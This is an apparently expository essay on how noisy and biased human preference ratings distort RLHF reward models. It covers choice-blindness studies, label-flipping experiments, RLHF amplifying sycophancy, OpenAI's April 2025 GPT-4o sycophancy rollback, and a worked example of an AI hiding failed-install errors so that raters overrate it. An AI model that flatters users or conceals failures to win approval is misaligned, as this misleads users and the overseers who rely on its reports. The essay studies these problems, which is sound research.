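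Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or let pass the other 91.0%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 86.2% to 94.2%, but it should be somewhat wider because it treats the swaps as independent, although each person saw four. Fifty people is a small sample, and Wu acknowledges that professional raters may behave differently, but chance alone can't explain a rate this high. The original experiment of this kind, which used photographs of faces, found a rate of 87%.

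In one case, a participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

AI models sorted the written reasons into four kinds, and Wu checked the results by hand:

| Kind of justification | Share of swaps | Example |
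|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the answer originally chosen | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
| Fits the swapped answer | 21.0% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The second row is evidence that the choices were not arbitrary. In more than a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had actually chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Only about a fifth of the justifications drew on the substituted answer.

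### Noticing a swap and having a preference

People who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two similar experiments with pictures on a computer. Afterwards they gave participants a sheet with all the pairs and asked which ones had involved a swap. Participants picked out 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or 65.5%. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but people's pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Nine of Wu's participants likewise never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

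Wu replies that silent noticing makes no difference to a developer, because a rater who notices a wrong label and says nothing leaves it in the data. That would be a good reply if rating platforms swapped answers and asked raters to confirm them, but platforms ordinarily store the click straight away, and nothing shown later can change it. Wu also concedes that many professional platforms keep both answers on screen. The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on raters to catch errors in the stored record. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that had picked the wrong preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release.

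Asking people to repeat a comparison can show whether their choice was arbitrary. Wu leaves this to future work, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

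If the first choices had been arbitrary, at most half would have matched. We can roughly estimate reliability by treating the two occasions as two equally good raters and applying the agreement formula from the Dawid–Skene model. With an agreement rate of 0.68, the formula gives (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = 0.8, so each choice matched the person's settled preference about 80% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because people may have remembered some of their first choices.

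Wu's participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The same formula gives a reliability of 67%, or a likelihood ratio of about 2. The dataset's creators had agreed with their own raters 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels are noise. The formula gives a noise rate of about 25%. Both estimates count every disagreement as an error, though some are surely differences in taste.

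Replacing people with AI judges doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu had fifteen language models choose an answer and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the opposite. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models could check their earlier reply, which was still in the conversation. When that reply was only a letter, with no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often. When Wu instead stated the model's choice correctly but openly urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

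### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu's last experiment measured how much damage unreliable labels do. Wu randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of HH-RLHF's training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the resulting data with the ordinary loss.

The average margin, the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, halved at an estimated flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the recorded winner scores higher, fell much less. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%, and reached chance only at 50%.

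A random choice is right half the time, so about a third of all ratings would have to be random to flip 16.3% of them, and about two thirds to flip 32.6%. These flips would add to the errors already in HH-RLHF.

Flipped labels can shrink the margin without lowering accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Suppose raters would choose A over B 90% of the time, a margin of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. With 16.3% of the labels flipped, the recorded share for A falls to about 77% and the best-fitting margin to 1.21. The margin has shrunk by almost half, but A still scores higher. With unlimited data, that remains true for any flip rate below 50%. By this calculation, the margin for a 90% preference halves at a flip rate of about 19%, and the margin for a very weak preference halves at 25%. Wu's two figures fall on either side of that range, so training details must matter too. The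 models differ in design as well as size, so we can't attribute the larger one's robustness to its size alone.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every reward shrinks by half, halving the drift penalty τ restores the same language model, and noise-corrected losses can restore the margins when the developer knows the flip rate. A change in the order of the answers is more serious, and it may not show up in accuracy either. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while about 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably happen whenever someone retrained the model.

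Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their margins. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed how the smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs. Flipping those with the largest margins changed the order of only 23%. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. AI judges also accepted swaps more often when their first preference was weak.

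This result is surprising because the label on a true close call carries little information, so reversing it should do little harm. The ordinary loss also produces its largest updates on labels that contradict a confident prediction, so flipping the clear cases should do more harm. Wu doesn't describe how to calculate the margins used to sort the pairs, and I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

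To see how the corrupted models affect outputs, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer, and graded the selection with the model trained on the original labels. That model's own selections scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. This advantage shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% it was effectively zero.

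The corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidate answers grew, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimisation. But the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, so even random scores would show this rise. This is a good reason not to treat a reward model's own score as a sign of progress, with or without flipped labels. No person judged the selected answers, so the experiment shows a loss only according to another reward model.

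### Four kinds of response

Wu flipped labels that someone had once given for a reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether there was a reason in the first place. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. They sort ratings into four kinds, with examples from PRISM in which one person scored the same answer more than once on a 100-point scale:

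| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A misread task or answer | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
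| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

To find such cases, they looked for raters who had scored the same or nearly the same item twice in PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 scored answers from 1,500 people (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Of 683 pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points, so four fifths were fairly stable. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the AI model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They acknowledge that these proportions don't describe ratings in general, because they classified only inconsistent ones.

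The classification also depends on what the researchers thought a person could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. But the inconsistency could also come from the other answers shown alongside the greeting. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how PRISM participants rated up to four answers in the opening turn, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with the numbers hidden. "Hi there!" could deserve a higher score beside three clumsy greetings than beside three better ones. The people who trained virtual dogs did have a preference, and they also judged the same step differently depending on what they had seen before.

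Ghafouri and colleagues also used a second dataset to test the effect of wording. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

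The first reactor request scored 79.6 on average and the second 64.7, so the wording shifted raters' scores in a common direction. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were almost equal, 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of raters gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart. Adding more raters would average out the individual differences in the app pair but not the shared shift in the reactor pair. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree. Some raters may have read "maximize reactor power output" as a question about efficiency.

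### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what happens to majority verdicts when a developer drops inconsistent raters. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so they measured consistency differently. They had language models sort the requests into themes such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme.

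The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers also drew panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering flips the majority classification of 18.6% of requests. Their appendix lists 17 flips out of 150 when the panels came from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. These total 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine both comparisons. If so, dropping the less consistent raters would flip only about 11%.

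The measure is also a doubtful guide to consistency. Suppose two people rate a mild, a borderline and a severe request about child safety. One gives 90 to all three, and the other gives 20, 50 and 90. The first looks perfectly consistent because their ratings don't vary, but the second has drawn distinctions that the dataset was built to test. This could partly explain the difference in harshness, since someone who condemns everything on a theme tends to have low variation and a high average.

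Ghafouri and colleagues report that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, in reply to the worry that inconsistent raters are a different sort of person. But the ratio correlates at −0.65 with a rater's average harm score. A developer who filters by it will therefore mostly remove lenient raters, whatever their background, and leniency about borderline requests may be a real opinion. Measuring the effect of inconsistency itself would require comparing equally lenient raters. Dropping a random half of the raters would also show how many borderline verdicts flip even without filtering by the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

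### The likelihood ratio of a rating without a preference

If a rater has no preference and chooses at random, the vote has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistency, because raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent. The remedy depends on the cause, but the ratio is the same whether the rater was bored or had no opinion.

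Usually the learner can't tell which votes are random. Suppose 30% are random and the rest are right 80% of the time. A vote for A then has a probability of 0.71 if A is better and 0.29 if A is worse, a ratio of about 2.4, compared with 4 if no votes were random. In the running example, the vote raises the probability that A is better from 0.6 to 0.79 instead of 0.857.

Suppose that the 30% always pick the answer on the left, like the people who favoured the rightmost stockings. If A is on the left, a vote for A favours A by a ratio of 0.86/0.44, or about 2. A vote for B favours B by 0.56/0.14, or 4, because nobody picks the right-hand answer out of habit. The learner can use both ratios if it has the order of the answers, but it has to use 2.4 for every vote if the platform shuffles them without recording the order. If the platform always puts the newer model's answer on the left, the habit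 becomes a shared bias in favour of the newer model.

The same applies to wording. Scores of 100 for one phrasing and 0 for another are evidence about how the phrasing affects people, but a learner can use them that way only if the dataset records the exact wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They object that a standard noise model would treat this person the same as someone whose choices depend on the order of the answers.

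They also argue that a richer noise model can't replace their four kinds, because each needs different handling. But they recommend excluding non-attitudes, and a noise model can do the same by giving those ratings a likelihood ratio of 1. Identifying these ratings is harder, and for that a developer needs repeated or reworded questions as well as a better formula.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing raters 5% of items twice would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. With 20 repeats, though, a rater's agreement rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so someone whose true rate is 68% can easily appear to be choosing at random. The average over all raters is more precise, and a developer could use it to estimate how informative a typical vote is.

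Repeating a question can't reveal that raters interpret it differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently, and their ratings are good evidence about different properties of the answer. Repetition also can't reveal a consistent bias, since someone who always chooses the longer answer will repeat every choice and look perfectly reliable.

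## Flattery and hidden information as shared errors of raters

Flattery can produce a consistent bias of this kind. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer praises the plan and the other points out the flaw. The flattering answer has a reward 0.3 lower, but every rater adds 0.5 for the flattery, so it looks better by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 1, raters choose it 55% of the time, compared with 43% without the bias.

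Now take a learner that doesn't know about the bias. It gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the flattering answer is better by 0.2 and that it is worse by 0.3. The second is true, but if the votes split as expected, the learner becomes sure of the first:

| Ratings | Votes for the flattering answer | Learner's probability that it is better | 95% interval for the gap, estimated from the votes alone |
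|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 0.65 | −0.68 to 1.08 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.96 | −0.19 to 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | practically 1 | 0.16 to 0.24 |

The true gap of −0.3 lies inside the interval only in the first row. More ratings shrink the interval around the wrong number.

A learner that allows for a possible bias does a little better. If $r$ is the true gap and $b$ the bias, the votes determine only the sum, $r + b = 0.2$. Suppose the learner has independent normal priors for $r$ and $b$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited votes, its estimate of $r$ is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and its probability that the flattering answer is better is 0.56. It is no longer confidently wrong, but more votes can't reduce its remaining uncertainty.

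*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same data but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only the data picks each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

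A developer could measure the effect of praise separately by showing raters two versions of one answer that differ only in the praise. If 62% choose the version with praise, its effect is about 0.5 in log-odds, and the learner can subtract that amount. Subtracting all of it assumes that the praise is worth nothing to the user, and these votes can't confirm that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

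In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

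For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.2 above. The flattering answer then gets the higher combined score only if the thumbs signal has more than 60% of the total weight. If another change shrinks the main signal's penalty to 0.1, any share above a third is enough.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Such tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A test that counts users' approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to win approval, because the same bias affects both the test and the model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the model because users had responded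 well, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that it would put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction. That would help only if people come to regret being flattered.

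OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The case is therefore better evidence that users' ratings can fail to reveal a model's sycophancy than that they caused it.

### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

A 55% preference for flattery can turn into a model that flatters nearly all the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this to the way RLHF uses rewards. If flattering answers score 0.2 higher, RLHF with a drift penalty of strength τ multiplies their odds by $e^{0.2/\tau}$. For a starting model that flatters 30% of the time, the new rates are:

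| τ | Raters with the bias (+0.2) | Raters without it (−0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.1% |

In general, answers differ in reward within each group. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate of agreement changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]},$$

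with both terms calculated over the starting model's answers. Under weak optimisation (a large τ), the direction depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and 10% score +2. Agreeing answers are worse on average, and at τ = 10 their odds fall slightly. At τ = 0.5 their odds rise more than fivefold, because training favours the few that score +2.

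To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of many ordinary answers, the share of sycophantic answers grew with the number of candidates on those prompts and shrank on the others. The measured rewards therefore predicted whether selection would increase or reduce sycophancy, but the experiment did not trace those rewards back to the people who supplied the preferences.

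The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting rate. In the business-plan example it is 0.2, which returns the model to flattering 30% of the time. Unbiased raters would have reduced that to 2% at τ = 0.1. The penalty cancels only the apparent advantage of 0.2, not the whole bias of 0.5. The remedy also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and false beliefs during training. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not test it, although they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

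They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts. If the conjecture is right, using independent raters would reduce this part of the bias, but not a general preference for supportive answers.

### Failures that raters cannot see

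Raters who dislike flattery can still share an error if they all see the same incomplete record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If one package fails to install, the system can suppress the error message. The rater then finds nothing in the log about that package, which could also mean the system never tried to install it.

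Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user discovers it later at a bad moment. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that nothing was tried. The rater therefore values the silent log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 and prefers it to the visible error, even when it conceals a failure that is worse by 3. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 25%.

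The error doesn't come from carelessness. The rater's 10% estimate may have been accurate early in training, when the system rarely hid errors, but training on these ratings makes hiding more common, so the estimate goes out of date. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how often the system behaved in each way would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing any particular outcome.

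Making raters more suspicious isn't a general solution. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A rater who suspects that silence means the system skipped the job will prefer a long, detailed log, even though the user would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: giving up real value to correct a rater's low opinion of the result. They call the fault in the first example deceptive inflation: looking better by making raters overestimate the result more. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. They prove that when what raters see depends only on what happened, any worse policy that RLHF with unlimited comparisons prefers to a truly best one must have at least one of these faults.

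They then gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs in four small simulations. The learner found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine the reward.

This ambiguity remains even when the learner has a perfectly accurate model of the rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 5, any pair of values that averages 5 fits the ratings. Both cases could be worth 5, or success with suppression could be worth 105 and success without it −95. A learner that settled on the second pair would train the system to suppress error messages.

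### Modelling what the rater believes

Those simulations describe a rater's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe it with a list of features the rater cares about. If $w_k$ is the value the rater places on feature $k$, then

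$$\text{true value} = \sum_k w_k\,u_k, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_k w_k\,v_k,$$

where $u_k$ is how much of the feature the output has and $v_k$ is how much the rater believes it has. The learner must know the features, the $u_k$ and the $v_k$. It uses the ratings to find the weights $w_k$.

One of their examples concerns computer code with a security flaw that the rater misses. With numbers added, it looks like this:

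| Code | What it contains | What the rater believes it contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | Working code, security flaw | Working code | 2 |
| Second program | Working code, security flaw | Working code, security flaw | −3 |

The first rating shows that working code is worth 2. The second shows that a security flaw lowers a program's value by 5, so the first program is actually worth −3, and the learner can correct the rating of 2 without asking the rater again. The first rating alone would fit any value for the flaw, including a positive one.

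In general, the learner can recover the true value of every output if it can build each output's actual features by adding and subtracting combinations of features that raters have perceived. Otherwise, some changes to the weights alter the true values without altering any rating, so the ratings leave those values ambiguous. Raters can be wrong about many outputs, as long as they sometimes notice each relevant feature and the learner knows when they did.

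Assumptions about people's values can replace some ratings. For example, a learner needs a child's ratings of four stories to find out how much the child likes each of four features. If the learner starts with the assumption that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three ratings are enough.

The hard part is knowing what the rater believed. If the learner wrongly assumes that the rater saw the flaw in the first program, it will treat a rating of 2 as approval of insecure code. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings leave no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, much as Hong and colleagues found for models of behaviour. But overlooking that a rater missed a serious flaw is a large error, so the proof doesn't rule out a large error in the inferred reward.

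Lang and Forré show that the learner can also use a broader model of the rater, as long as that model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity, so it needs more varied ratings. They suggest building one from a language model. Its internal representations would supply the features, and prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator would supply the rater's beliefs. They didn't test this, and they note that the prompt may change what the model writes without changing the representations that the method depends on.

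A bias that the learner understands can make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can walk towards either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so the learner can't infer anything about the rewards from that choice. An over-optimistic person walks towards the larger reward, so the learner can infer which one is larger.

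### Beliefs about what the system can do

Raters may also judge an action by what they expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but much worse for a poor one. A rater who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the cliff road, and a car that learns from that preference may drive off the cliff.

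In their model, the rater scores each action by its value if the trained system then behaves as the rater expects. Suppose the rater misjudges one action's value by δ. Under simplified conditions, with noiseless comparisons of single steps and a separate decision for every situation, the system's total reward falls by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. Dandekar and colleagues extend this to several errors by using the largest one, but that is too optimistic. If a rater undervalues the best action by 0.6 and overvalues another by 0.6, the system can lose almost 1.2 in a single step.

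They tested the idea on a small grid with cliffs, using simulated raters and varying how often the agent moved at random. When it never moved at random, its average score was 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed it had perfect control, because the latter's feedback taught it to walk near the cliffs. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10% random moves, where raters who assumed perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47).

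In a driving-simulator study, some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. All then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and nobody trained a car on the results.

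A vote for the cautious clip is evidence about both the value of caution and the rater's opinion of the car. If every rater watches the same introductory video, its effect becomes a shared bias. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's current behaviour, and warn that a developer who hid the failures would be manipulating the ratings.

### Values and errors in the same behaviour

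All these corrections rely on knowing something about the rater in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't learn it from behaviour instead, because more than one account of people's values and errors will fit what they do, even across many situations.

One model splits a person into a reward function $R$, which says what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and includes every bias. The learner sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. Even a learner that predicts the person perfectly can't rule out a reward function under which the learner's own actions cause at least half of the greatest possible loss.

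Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and list three absurd explanations that are very short:

- The person values nothing, and the planner simply produces the observed behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
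- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

A sensible explanation would also have to record how strong each bias is, so they conjecture that it is longer. This part of the argument is weak. Human behaviour is complicated, so the shortest way to generate it could still be a long, sensible account of values and biases. One can also invent a law of physics that merely lists every event, but that hardly shows that simplicity is useless in physics.

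Their argument about reversed values is stronger. If a planner and a reward fit a person's behavior, the opposite reward fits equally well when paired with a planner that does the reverse, and this second pair takes about as long to describe. The sign ambiguity of β therefore extends to any model of a person. In a neural reward model, flipping the sign of the last layer reverses every preference without adding parameters.

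### How much a modest assumption can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about people's values or reasoning, which they call normative assumptions, would make it possible to infer the rest from the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This could rule out explanations in which people systematically defeat their own aims, and it would give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, but they thought it extremely difficult to apply and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

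In the business-plan example, the weakest such assumption, that raters do better than chance, determines the sign of β but not which answer is better. The flattering answer could be better by 0.2 with no bias, or worse by 0.3 with a bias of 0.5.

Suppose the learner also assumes that people judge better when they have more time. If the share who choose the flattering answer falls from 55% to 45% after ten minutes' thought, the apparent gap moves from +0.2 to −0.2, and the learner can rank the honest answer higher. If the share stays at 55%, the learner can't tell whether there was no bias or the bias persisted despite the extra thought.

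The test with two versions of one answer needs a different assumption. It shows that praise adds 0.5 to the ratings, which leaves a gap of −0.3 from everything else. If the praise has a real value of $v$ to the user, the true gap is $v - 0.3$. To order the answers correctly, the learner only has to assume that $v$ is below 0.3, which seems safe when the user is about to put their savings into a flawed plan.

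Giving raters more time wouldn't help them catch the hidden installation error, because the log doesn't show it. But a developer could show a sample of raters the full record and measure how their ratings change. Treating the better-informed ratings as closer to what people value is also a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

Armstrong and Mindermann are right that behaviour alone can't identify the error, but a developer can sometimes correct a particular error with an assumption that most people would accept. That assumption may not hold in other cases. If someone shares their first poem instead of a business plan, encouragement may be worth more than 0.3, in which case a learner that treats all praise as bias would rank the answers incorrectly.

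## Demski's proposal for feedback that can be reinterpreted

A learner may have already used votes of praise before it becomes clear whether the praise was deserved. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that the learner should then be able to reinterpret those votes. Demski, at the time a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the claim that no kind of feedback should be trusted completely. Teachers make mistakes, demonstrations contain slips, dictionaries contain spelling errors, and a fault can corrupt a reward signal.

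The main example is language. Children hear plenty of incorrect speech but mostly don't learn the errors. Adults can usually tell whether a sentence is correct, but not always, and the grammar rules they can state hold in typical cases but fail in others. Common usage, people's judgements and explicit rules therefore all provide a lot of information about correct English, but each could be wrong. Statisticians often choose one measure as a "gold standard" and treat it as the truth. Nearly everyone learns to speak English even though it has no such standard.

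In principle, a Bayesian learner doesn't need a gold standard either, because it can condition on whatever feedback it has and calculate the probability of any hypothesis. Demski worries that this works only with the right prior, which includes the right assumptions about how feedback relates to the truth. The learner could get those assumptions from people too, but people don't fully endorse their own reactions, so that feedback is also imperfect.

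### From uncertain to reinterpretable feedback

Some existing methods let a teacher express doubt. With a Jeffrey update, the teacher can label a picture 90% cat, 9% dog and 1% anything else, and later evidence can still overturn the label. But the teacher has to supply the correct probabilities, which Demski expects to be a serious problem in practice. Pearl's virtual evidence requires only the direction and strength of the evidence, and soft labels are a similar method in machine learning.

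These methods can weaken feedback, but they don't let the learner revise its interpretation of that feedback. If a learner has multiplied its odds by 4 because of a vote for A, the factor stays at 4 whatever the learner later finds out about the rater. Demski wants the learner to be able to revise the factor as well, and calls feedback that allows this "reinterpretable".

For example, a learner might discover that someone's ratings get worse just before lunch. Suppose this person answers 9 of 10 check questions correctly in the afternoon and 5 of 10 just before lunch. A learner that ignores the time estimates 70% accuracy and gives every vote a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If it has recorded the time of each vote, it can give afternoon votes a ratio of 9 and votes just before lunch a ratio of 1, including votes it has already used.

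A learner may also abandon the category that a label refers to. If it drops the distinction between "fruit" and "vegetable" because it isn't useful, it shouldn't have to throw away thousands of labels, because the fact that someone called a tomato a vegetable is still evidence about how people cook tomatoes.

Words can be ambiguous too. "Weird" often means unusual, but sometimes it means bad. A learner might count "weird" as neutral for months before noticing that one rater uses it only for answers they dislike. The learner should then reinterpret that rater's earlier uses of the word as complaints.

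### A rater who fails a check

Suppose a rater is either 90% reliable or guessing, and the learner considers these equally likely. The learner starts at even odds between A and B, and the rater votes for A. The chance of that vote is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if A is better and 0.3 if B is, so the learner's probability that A is better rises to 0.7. Its estimate of the rater's reliability doesn't change, because a reliable rater and a guesser were equally likely to choose A.

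The rater then answers five questions with known answers and gets only two right. The probability of that record is $0.9^2 \times 0.1^3 = 0.00081$ for a reliable rater and $0.5^5 = 0.03125$ for a guesser. The probability that the rater is reliable therefore drops from 50% to 2.5%, and the probability of A becomes

$$0.025 \times 0.9 + 0.975 \times 0.5 \approx 0.51.$$

A learner that stored only the instruction "multiply the odds of A by 7/3" stays at 0.7, because the check questions had nothing to do with A or B. The table gives the result for other scores:

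| Check questions right | Probability that the rater is reliable | A, if the learner kept the vote and its source | A, after a fixed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 95% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
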